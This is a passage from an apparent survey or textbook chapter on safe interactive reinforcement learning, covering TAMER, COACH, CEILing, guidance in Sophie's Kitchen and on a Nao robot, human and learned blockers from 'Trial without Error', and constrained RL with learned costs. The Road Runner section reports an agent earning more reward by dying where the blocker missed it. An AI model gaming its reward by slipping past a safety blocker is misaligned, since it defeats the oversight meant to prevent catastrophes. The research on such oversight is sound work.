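The agent's short-sightedness makes this worse. When the teacher punishes the last step before the fall, the agent learns nothing about the step before that, unless the two look alike. The teacher therefore has to judge each dangerous approach.

When the feedback stops, the 2009 version leaves its model unchanged, since silence is ambiguous. Most of the Tetris teachers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game, and their programs kept playing with what they had learned. Later versions did not always work this way. In the 2012 maze experiment, the program updated its model at every step, whether or not anyone had pressed a button. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, told their teachers that giving no feedback meant the behaviour was neutral. If the program counts silence as a zero, it gradually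 unlearns a teacher's earlier warnings after the teacher stops responding. Nexi's remote had a button to switch learning off, which could prevent this.

### Approval compared with the robot's usual behaviour

TAMER works best if a teacher gives the same action the same mark every time. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog was not really learning. Its behaviour in the first two rounds differed between groups, but in the third and last round it took the same safe but slow route for every group.

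People rated the first step of that last round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. Individual ratings varied widely within each group, but on average people praised the step if they had seen the dog improve and disapproved of it otherwise.

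MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, which is its action value minus the average value of what the agent does now:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(s,a')\,Q^\pi(s,a')$$

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the parcel robot can move along the edge of the stairs (value 0), pass 20 cm from it (value 5) or keep to the far wall (value 10). While the robot nearly always moves along the edge, passing at 20 cm has an advantage of about +5, and the teacher praises it. Once the robot nearly always keeps to the wall, passing at 20 cm has an advantage of about −5, and the teacher scolds it. Praise for keeping to the wall fades from 10 to 0 as it becomes a habit. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use all of these patterns deliberately.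 TAMER would treat the early praise and the later scolding as contradictory ratings of the same action.

Their algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It doesn't store action values or predict the teacher's signal, but changes the policy directly. After feedback f on action a, it moves the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

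The gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the probability of action a fastest, so praise makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps frequent actions from gaining probability only because the agent tries them more often. For a simple policy with three equally likely actions and a step size α of 0.5, three punishments of −1 lower the probability of "forward" from 33% to 23%, then 15%, then 8%, and it never reaches zero. A TAMER agent can stop choosing a punished action immediately, while a COACH agent in this example would still drive toward the stairs about one time in twelve after three punishments.

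If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. But a human teacher can't see the policy and has to guess it from the robot's behaviour.

In a simulated grid, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning under three kinds of programmed feedback. Each algorithm more or less did best with the feedback it was built for. COACH learned fastest when the feedback was the exact advantage, while TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When each action received a fixed mark, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, and Q-learning did badly. The grid contained cells to avoid, but the paper reports only the number of steps to the goal, so readers can't tell which algorithm entered those cells least.

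The physical tests used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers used a pink ball and a cylinder to teach it five behaviours, such as following the ball or backing away from it. The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes with COACH, but with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones and not the two that combined earlier lessons. The test measured whether the robot learned the intended behaviour and how long it took, but not safety. There was only one teacher, who knew how the algorithm worked.

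A demonstration on the same robot shows that weaker praise can make a robot abandon the behavior being praised. The teacher used many rapid rewards to train the TAMER agent to stay still when it saw the ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The teacher rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. Suppose the model predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. With a learning rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. This is a strong argument for using COACH in a robot that should stop near people or stairs.

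COACH handles delay by applying each button press to the action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For the ordinary buttons on the TurtleBot, the weight halved for every 0.45 seconds further back in time. A third button, worth +4, was for rewarding a long sequence of actions. Its weight took almost four minutes to halve, which was longer than it took to train any behaviour, so it also strengthened any near miss during the sequence.

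When the teacher stops pressing, the feedback f is zero and COACH does not change the policy. This suits a teacher whose praise naturally fades. But if the teacher leaves after praising the robot for passing 20 cm from the stairs, the robot may continue to pass that close and never learn to keep to the far wall.

In dangerous places where no teacher has given feedback, a COACH agent relies on what its policy has learned from similar inputs. The TurtleBot's program detected only the colours of the ball and the cylinder in the camera image, so it would not have detected a staircase. With neither object in view, the robot would have followed its general preference among actions. If the teacher had mostly praised driving forward, it could well have driven forward.

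### Adding corrections on a robot arm

An agent can learn from a mark of disapproval that something was wrong, but not what to do instead. In a pilot study with 16 students and two simulated tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the agent learned better from demonstrations than from feedback through TAMER. The gap nearly disappeared when students tried feedback second, so some of it came from their unfamiliarity with the buttons.

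Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, let the teacher do both. Their system, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), trains a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. It first learns from 10 demonstrations. The arm then attempts the task while the teacher watches with a remote controller, and the program stores every time step with a weight q:

- **q = 1** is the default and means that the behaviour is good.
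- **q = 0** applies once the teacher flips a switch because the arm has gone wrong in a way that is hard to correct. It stays at 0 until the teacher flips the switch back.
- **q = α** applies while the teacher nudges the arm onto a better path. The number α is the ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps, so with 80 uncorrected and 20 corrected steps, each corrected one counts four times.

Training minimises −q log π(a|s), which makes each stored action more likely in proportion to its weight q. The method has no reward to accumulate, so it is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

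The scheme treats silence as approval, so if the teacher looks away while the arm scrapes the table, the arm learns to scrape it. Disapproval is also weaker than in COACH, because a weight of 0 makes the program ignore a step without making the action less likely.

Ten people tried the system in a simulator after five minutes of practice. Each method had three runs per task, each with a different person. The table gives the percentage of test attempts that succeeded without help.

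| Simulated task | 10 demonstrations only | With approval marks | With corrections | With both (CEILing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78 | 81 | 89 | 92 |
| Push a button | 25 | 41 | 91 | 94 |
| Lift the lid off a saucepan | 28 | 42 | 85 | 96 |
| Unplug a charger | 20 | 32 | 83 | 95 |

Most of the improvement came from the corrections. Marks alone improved the starting policy by 3 to 16 percentage points, and adding marks to corrections gained 3 to 12. With three runs each, the smallest differences mean little. Chisari and colleagues attribute the poor result for marks alone partly to small timing errors, which let bad steps into the stored data. The marks only decided which steps to keep, so this was not a test of TAMER or COACH. All ten participants said the marks were useful, because they could not always correct the arm.

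A real robot arm trained with CEILing learned to reach for an object, push a box, pick up a cube and pull a plug. Training took 42 to 61 minutes per task, and the teacher corrected 16 to 24% of the steps. The arm succeeded in 83 to 95% of 75 test attempts. Chisari and colleagues did not run the other methods on the real arm. They note that a teacher can stop the robot when it behaves unsafely, but they don't report how often this happened.

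The finished policy has learned nothing from the steps the teacher rejected. In an unfamiliar dangerous position, the arm makes whatever movement its network derives from the camera image, and it has not learned to avoid any movement. If it kept learning without a teacher, each of its mistakes would get a weight of 1.

More recent work on real robots has moved further towards correction. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), *GAINS* (2026) and *UniIntervene++* (2026) all rely on a person taking control of the robot. A takeover can also signal disapproval, because the moment the person steps in shows that something was going wrong.

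## Guidance before an action and its effect on failures

A teacher can praise or punish a robot only after it has acted, which may be too late if the robot is at the top of a staircase. Guidance comes before the action. The teacher points something out, and the agent restricts its next choice to actions that involve it. The best-known experiments on guidance date from 2006, when Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that people were trying to guide a learning program that could not use guidance.

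### Rewards for things that had not happened yet

The program was a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has to learn to bake a cake. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The doctoral thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) lists one solution that takes 28 actions. The possible positions and contents of the objects give about 10,000 states.

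Some of these are disaster states, such as having the eggs in the oven. When Sophie reaches one, the program sends a reward of −1, ends the trial and puts everything back on the shelf. Nothing breaks, so researchers can let Sophie fail any number of times and count the failures.

Sophie learns by standard Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3, the same as the parcel robot's. The teacher gives rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. In the first study, 18 people taught Sophie this way. They could reward the situation as a whole or attach the reward to one object, and they were told that both were feedback on what Sophie had done.

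Many players used the object rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of these rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. The clearest sign was a reward for the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, where it starts. There was nothing to praise, so the player could only have meant that Sophie should pick the object up. Fifteen players did this at least once, and several confirmed in interviews that their object rewards were about the future. Thomaz calls these anticipatory rewards.

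Q-learning credits every reward to the last action. Suppose the parcel robot has just turned towards the stairs, and the teacher gives +1 for the door at the far end, meaning "go there next". The value of turning towards the stairs rises from 0 to 0.3, so the teacher's attempt to steer the robot away from the stairs makes it more likely to turn towards them next time. Sophie's players had much the same problem. Many concluded, correctly, that the object rewards "did not seem to be working", and stopped using them.

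### A second mouse button

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a separate way to point ahead. The new version of the game goes through five steps for each action:

1. Sophie pauses for 1.5 seconds.
2. During the pause, the teacher can right-click an object that Sophie is facing.
3. If the teacher has clicked, the program picks at random among the available actions that involve that object. If not, it picks at random among the actions with the highest or nearly the highest values.
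4. Sophie carries out the action, and the teacher has a moment to reward it.
5. The program updates the action value in the usual way.

At the start of a trial, Sophie has seven possible actions: turning left, turning right, and picking up any of the five objects. A click on the bowl leaves only picking up the bowl, so guidance in that situation amounts to a command. But the teacher can click only on objects, not places, and so cannot direct Sophie away from the oven.

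Step 3 also has a safety weakness, because a guided choice ignores the action values. If one of the actions involving the clicked object leads to a disaster, the agent is as likely to choose it as the others, however many times it has ended badly before. Ignoring what the agent has learned from its accidents is acceptable only if the teacher is paying attention.

### What happened to the failures

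Thomaz tested the guidance in two ways. The first was a best case, with Thomaz as the expert teacher. In ten sessions, the expert gave a reward after every action. In ten more, the expert also guided Sophie at every opportunity. Each session started with a fresh agent and used a simplified task without the stirring step. The second test used ordinary players on the full task, 11 with guidance and 17 without.

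| Average per session | Expert, no guidance | Expert, guidance | Players, no guidance | Players, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed trials before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Distinct states visited | 44 | 26 | 124 | 63 |

Failures fell by 48% for the expert and 38% for the players. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

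The last row suggests why. Because Q-learning's table stores each state separately, the parcel robot may have to fall at each of 20 spots beside the stairs to learn that they are all dangerous. If guidance keeps it near the far wall and it reaches only five of those spots, it never has to learn about the other 15 by falling.

Guided players also kept Sophie in good states more of the time. Thomaz counted a state as good if it was on a route to the finished cake at most 25% longer than the shortest one. Sophie spent 72% of the time in good states with guidance and 60% without. This amounts to roughly 100 actions outside the good states per session with guidance, compared with about 320 without.

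Guidance seems to have prevented failures mostly by shortening the learning. There were 2.3 failures per 100 actions for the unguided players and 3.2 for the guided ones. This comparison is a little unfair to guidance, because the unguided players practised for longer after their first success, which added many actions and hardly any failures. Still, there is no sign here that a guided action was less likely to end in failure than an unguided one. With the expert, the rate fell only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.5.

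If a robot needs a repair after each accident, shorter learning benefits its owner, who pays for 12 repairs instead of 19. It is almost useless for a robot that the first accident destroys, because the guided players still saw Sophie fail 11 times on average before it baked its first cake.

Guidance may not have caused the whole difference between the two groups of players. Thomaz recruited the guided players afterwards, so people were not randomly assigned to the groups. The unguided players also appear to be mostly the people from the first study, who could attach rewards to objects. If so, they were sending Sophie anticipatory rewards that the program misread. The guided players could not attach rewards to objects, so part of the improvement may come from removing these misleading rewards. The pause in the guided version may also have helped by giving players more time to think about Sophie's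 last action.

The expert comparison avoids most of these problems because the same person taught in both conditions. But that person had designed the system, knew which result to hope for, and worked on an easier task.

Finally, the comparison covers only training. An agent that has visited 63 of about 10,000 states has learned little about what to do in the rest. This may never matter as long as the agent stays on the route the teacher showed it, but if somebody moves the bowl, Sophie may be in a new state with no teacher to give guidance.

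### Looking before acting, and undoing mistakes

A teacher can give better guidance if the robot shows what it is about to do. For another experiment, Thomaz put a shorter game online, without the bowl and the spoon. Before acting, Sophie now turned for one second towards the object of each action it was considering. It looked at several objects if several actions had similar values, and at only one if one action was clearly best.

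When Sophie looked around before acting, players gave 48% of their guidance at moments when Sophie had three or more actions to choose between, compared with 36% when Sophie didn't look around first. The share given when Sophie had three or fewer choices was 79%, compared with 85%. (Moments with exactly three choices count in both groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) These shifts are modest, and the comparison does not include failures.

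Looking around draws the teacher's help to places where the robot is uncertain, but the worst accidents may happen where it is confident and wrong. Suppose the parcel robot has mistakenly learned a high value for "forward" at the top step. It would glance ahead once and drive off, leaving the teacher less time to react than at a harmless spot where the robot couldn't decide.

The other follow-up needs no guidance. Thomaz argued that punishment also contains a hint about the next action, because the teacher wants the robot to get out of the situation. In the modified program, a reward below −0.25 makes Sophie reverse its last action if it can. For example, it turns right after turning left, or puts the eggs down after picking them up. It cannot reverse using one object on another, such as adding flour to a batter. The program still updates the action's value in the usual way.

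In the online game with 97 players, this reduced failures from 6.9 to 4.4 per session, and failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.9. The number of actions fell only from 256 to 224, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the failure rate fell this time, from 2.7 to 1.9 per 100 actions. The evidence is also better than the evidence for guidance, because the website randomly assigned players to the two versions.

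Undoing helps because it lets a teacher reverse an action before it leads to a failure. Picking up the eggs does no damage, but it is a step towards putting them in the oven, and a teacher who sees this coming can send Sophie back with one punishment. The method fails once the eggs are in the oven, because the trial is over. On a real robot, it also depends on whether the reverse movement restores the situation. A robot can back away from the stairs, but pulling its arm back does not right a cup it has knocked over. A late punishment could make things worse. The parcel robot might move towards the stairs and then away again. If the teacher's disapproval of the first move arrives after the second, the robot will undo the second and move back towards the stairs.

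### Guidance on a physical robot

*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) reports the first study of this method on a real robot. The robot was a Nao, the same type of small humanoid used in Mathewson and Pilarski's elbow experiment. Suay's thesis (2016) describes the study in detail.

The Nao sat at a table and had to sort magnetic objects into two cups, one for plain objects and one for patterned ones. It had 11 actions, such as taking a picture, picking up an object with the left hand, or moving the right hand to the side. The teacher watched through a webcam and could click on one of five regions: the left, middle or right of the table, or either of the robot's shoulders. A click on the left of the table narrowed the robot's choice to two actions, and a click on a shoulder narrowed it to five.

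Suay made sure that a click never left just one action on the list. If it did, the robot would be copying the teacher, so its policy could be no better than the teacher's decisions, and it would have little information about states that the teacher had not led it through. Guidance that limits exploration more tightly reduces accidents during learning, but it also leaves the robot knowing less about everything outside the limits.

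The Nao also differed from Sophie in how it chose among the actions that remained after a click. It usually took the one with the highest value and only occasionally a random one, so an action that the teacher had punished before was less likely to be repeated, even under guidance. Suay made this change because the Nao learned very slowly with the original rule, taking over 80 minutes even on the easier of two versions of the task.

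The two versions differed in how many features the robot used to describe an object. The small version used one, which gave 360 possible states, and the large version used four, which gave 6,480. The figures below are averages of three runs.

| | Small, no guidance | Small, guidance | Large, no guidance | Large, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
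| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Sum of the teacher's rewards | −45 | 17 | −75 | 58 |

Suay and Chernova conclude that guidance helps more when there are more states. Their training times support this, since guidance saved 22% in the small version and 44% in the large one. But guidance reduced the number of states visited by 48% in the small version and by only 38% in the large one, so its relative benefit was smaller in the large version if the concern is how many unfamiliar situations the robot gets into.

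The study didn't count accidents, and little on the table could have caused one. The closest measure of mistakes is the sum of rewards. After the first 20 actions, the teacher gave rewards only when the robot had made a mistake and for the five actions that followed, so a negative total means that the robot kept making mistakes. By that measure, guidance made a large difference, although the mistakes were harmless ones, such as dropping a magnet into the wrong cup.

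These results are more convincing than those from the kitchen because the Nao had to pass at least a short test on its own. Training ended only when it had put three objects into each cup without guidance or reward.

The results come from only three runs per condition, all taught by Suay, who had practised many times and followed a fixed procedure. Guidance also took a lot of work. In the large version, the teacher gave 114 guidance messages for 201 actions. This was manageable because an action took almost 10 seconds on average. A teacher could not keep up with a robot that picks a new action every 0.3 seconds, as Quintía's did.

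Suay later asked 31 people, most of them not roboticists, to teach a real Nao robot to clear small crawling toy robots off a table. Each person tried three teaching methods for ten minutes each. They got better results when the robot asked for help if it was unsure and they picked the exact action than when they gave rewards and used guidance to narrow its choice of actions.

### Speech, pointing and sliders

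*Human Interactive Robot Learning*, a December 2025 position paper, argues that people who interact with a robot while it learns can make its exploration safer and prevent catastrophic failures.

 *Human Interactive Robot Learning* presents this as a reason to do more such research, and the recent experiments support only parts of it.

In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025) gave people without robotics training several controls at once. A real robot arm performed two movements, and the person chose the better one on a screen. One group could only make this choice, while the other could also mark a movement as guidance for later ones or as something to avoid, demonstrate a movement by hand, and change the speed. A slider set how much the next movements would vary, so users could directly limit the robot's exploration. They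 could also save a good movement and return to it if the learning went wrong, a larger version of Sophie's undo.

The group with more controls taught the arm more successfully. Since they got all the extra controls together, this comparison can't show how much the guidance or the slider contributed. The study measured learning success and users' opinions of the controls, not accidents. "Guidance" also has a different meaning here, because users mark a movement after the arm has made it, so the mark can't prevent a collision during the first movement. The slider is more useful for preventing collisions, because a user who sees the arm getting close to an obstacle can reduce the variation before the next attempt.

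Clicking on a screen is awkward if the robot is moving around the house, and people would rather talk and point. Leonardo, an expressive robot in Thomaz's thesis, accepted spoken suggestions such as "Leo, try to Flip the Box" while it explored a set of toys. But robots sometimes misunderstand people. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 adults used speech and pointing to help a robot find cups and balls in a drawer, a shelf and a cabinet. The robot had learned by reinforcement how to conduct the interaction, but people were directing its search for an object, not its trial and error during learning. It completed 96% of 75 trials, but 6.4% of spoken inputs led to serious recognition errors and 13.6% of pointing gestures were incorrect.

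Those errors did little harm in a search, where the robot can ask again or look in the next place. They would matter more if guidance limited the robot's exploration. At the same error rate, about 15 of the 114 guidance messages in the larger Nao task would have pointed to the wrong region. Under Sophie's rule, guidance overrides the action values, so a misread gesture could lead the robot to take an action it had already learned to avoid.

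People can correct many of these misunderstandings if they notice them in time. Thomaz tested this by having 18 people teach the robot Leonardo the names of three buttons, using speech and pointing. They then had it switch all three on. For half of them, the robot followed their gestures with its eyes and looked confused when it had not understood. For the other half, it looked straight ahead. In sessions with at least two errors, the task took 112 seconds on average with these signals and 293 seconds without. When people saw the robot looking at the wrong button, they could correct it before it learned the wrong name.

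## Blocking dangerous actions and automating the block

The teacher in Sophie's Kitchen could point Sophie towards the bowl but had no way to keep Sophie away from the oven. With blocking, the agent chooses freely, and the teacher steps in only to stop a dangerous action before the robot carries it out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) developed a scheme in which a person blocks dangerous actions for a few hours, and a program trained on that person's decisions then takes over permanently. They tested it on Atari video games, where mistakes cause no physical damage, but their aim of learning a task without a single catastrophe also matters for robots.

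### How a person's decisions train a blocker

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the teacher finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learning car may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Nobody has to write a definition of danger, because the teacher's decisions supply it. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
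2. The teacher looks at both. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead and the agent gets its usual reward.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the teacher substitutes a safe action a*, and the agent gets a penalty instead of the usual reward.
4. The program records the state, the proposed action and whether the teacher blocked it.

When the parcel robot proposes "forward" at the top step, the teacher substitutes "left", and the agent receives −1 for "forward". This lowers the value of "forward" exactly as a first fall would have, but the robot stays on the landing.

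A neural network, the *blocker*, then learns from the recorded decisions to predict whether the teacher would block a given action in a given state. Once the blocker does well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaces the teacher. It doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it can also protect other agents doing the same task.

The blocker also needs safe actions to substitute for the ones it blocks. For two of the games, Saunders and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for choosing the substitute. In the third, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice, and the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous so that the agent had at least one option. On a robot, always allowing the least dangerous action would let a harmful one through whenever every available action was harmful.

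### Where to set the threshold

The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the parcel robot approaches the stairs at an unusual angle and the blocker scores "forward" at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the blocker allows the move and the robot falls. With a threshold of 0.1, it blocks the move, but it will also block some harmless moves elsewhere on the landing.

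Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, because the robot can fall down the stairs rather than just take a detour. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold for blocking actions and raising it only until the agent can learn the task. At the lowest setting, the robot would never be allowed to move forward, so it would be safe but unable to deliver parcels.

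### Results in three Atari games

Two of the researchers acted as teachers. For each game, a person watched every frame at reduced speed for about 4.5 hours. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Because losing at Atari does no real harm, the researchers had to decide what to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
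| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

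In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, a large improvement but still far from zero. A robot that chose an action every 0.3 seconds and had one accident per 10,000 actions would have an accident every 50 minutes.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked from catastrophic actions once the person had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the algorithm limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, which made the penalty too weak for a fair test. The unblocked agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they kept causing some in all three games. They also learned more slowly and scored much lower than the blocked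 agents.

In Pong, the cause was forgetting. In the parcel robot's table, the value of "forward" at the top step stays low until the robot goes back there. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so learning about one situation can change what it does in another. Once the agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it gets no new experience there, and learning about the rest of the game gradually overwrites the lesson until the agent eventually tries the catastrophic action again.

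Saunders and colleagues checked this by counting how often a trained agent still proposed catastrophic actions that the blocker then had to stop.

| How the agent chose actions | Catastrophic proposals per game, still learning | Catastrophic proposals per game, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

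Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

The blocked agent avoided catastrophes only because the blocker was still there. Removing the blocker while the agent kept learning would have caused catastrophes again. A designer who wants to remove it should at least switch off learning first and then test the policy alone.

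### Catastrophes that the last action can still prevent

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can still prevent it by changing course just before it happens. For example, when the Pong paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone, moving up keeps it out. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the paddle may already be too far from the ball to reach it. The mistake that lost the point may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

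All three experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the teacher had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and name an action that prevented it, but did not have to be good at the game. The teacher blocked the action that would have caused the harm, so the recorded decisions also showed which action to block.

A faster parcel robot would lose both advantages. If it needs 40 cm to stop and the teacher waits until it reaches the top step, no substitute action can keep it from falling. To block in time, the teacher has to judge the robot's speed and its braking distance, which may change with the weight of the parcel, and allow for their own reaction time. The researchers could slow Atari down to give the teacher more time, which isn't possible with a physical event such as a cup falling.

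### How much of the teacher's time it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the teacher's time, C, with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, and collected 120 of them:

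0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio of 166 was so low because a new agent tries catastrophic actions all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, the ratio rose to about 100,000. If the experiment had started with an agent that was already this careful, the calculation would have been:

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 111 days

Teaching the blocker one simple rule about a paddle would take 111 days of work around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days. A robot that starts from human demonstrations may well be more like the careful agent than the new one.

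The penalty makes the problem worse, because each block teaches the agent to stop producing the examples needed to train the blocker. In Space Invaders, after the teacher had blocked shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimate that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

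A robot's owner could do something similar by placing the robot at different points along the stairs, but would have to know where the dangers are. In a large environment, just reaching the dangers takes too long. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the human time needed. Their agent first learned to predict the result of each action. It then used these predictions to compare many random sequences of actions, and took the first action of the best one. A person blocked its dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before a learned blocker took over. An ordinary policy then started from the agent's successful attempts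 and kept learning with the blocker in place.

In a small simulated world where the agent had to cross an island without entering the water, this approach led to 22 catastrophes during training. Without a blocker, it led to 100. An ordinary agent caused 157 catastrophes with a blocker and 188 without one.

After 1,000 labelled steps, the blockers in this study caught at least 96% of dangerous moves in a separate test, yet adding a blocker prevented only about a sixth of the ordinary agent's catastrophes. This may be partly because the learning agent got into situations that the test didn't cover.

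### Situations unlike the training data

A blocker learns from the situations the agent met while a person was watching. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, and the blocker may not recognise the danger in them. This happened with an early version of the Road Runner blocker. The agent rarely died at first, but late in training it died almost as often as an agent with no oversight.

The agent could also earn more points by getting past the blocker, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it could score more than on the second. If an agent earns reward for something the blocker should prevent, learning will favour any version of it that the blocker misses. A robot, for example, might earn more reward by taking a shortcut past the stairs that saves a few seconds.

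Labelling mistakes were partly to blame. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They also suggest having the person resume labelling when the agent's behaviour changes.

### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

A person's labels can also teach the agent which actions to avoid, without stopping any of them. This approach builds on *constrained reinforcement learning*, which keeps safety apart from the reward. Each action has a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

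$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

In words, it maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit b.

A common solution, explained in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to add a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Suppose the parcel robot can earn a reward of 10 by driving along the edge of the stairs, with 0.5 unsafe steps on average, or 8 by keeping to the wall, with none. The limit is 0.1. When λ is 1, the edge route is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the robot takes it. Because 0.5 is over the limit, λ keeps rising. Once λ passes 4, the edge route is worth less than 8 and the robot moves to the wall.

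The designer no longer has to guess how large the penalty should be. But the penalty increases only after the robot has behaved unsafely. The limit also applies to an average, so a limit of 0.1 falls per crossing allows the robot to fall once every ten crossings.

Normally a programmer writes the cost function. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, designed a method that learns it from labels. It repeats four steps:

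1. The agent makes a number of attempts with its current policy.
2. The program selects the attempts that contain enough unfamiliar states and shows them to the teacher.
3. The teacher watches each attempt and then labels it segment by segment. A segment is unsafe if anything unsafe happened at any point in it.
4. A neural network learns from the labels which individual steps are unsafe, and the agent updates its policy using those costs and a price λ.

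The teacher sees each attempt only after it ends, so a label, unlike a block, cannot prevent an accident during that attempt. On a real robot, the early attempts would be as dangerous as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The network also has to work out which step made a segment unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for all its steps. In a long segment this product is close to zero whatever happens. If each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is 0.7%. Chirra and colleagues found that training directly on such products was unstable. They instead give every step the label of its whole segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate for taking action a in state s is

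$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where n_safe and n_unsafe measure how often that step occurs in safe and in unsafe segments. A step gets a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half. For the parcel robot, the counts might look like this:

| Step | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | p_safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" in the doorway | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0 |
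| "Forward" half a metre from the stairs | 4 | 10 | 0.29 | 1 |
| "Forward" at the top step | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The step half a metre from the stairs is harmless, but it gets a cost because it usually comes just before a fall. This caution is welcome near a staircase. If the labels are correct and cover every state, the method's only mistakes are to give harmless steps a cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

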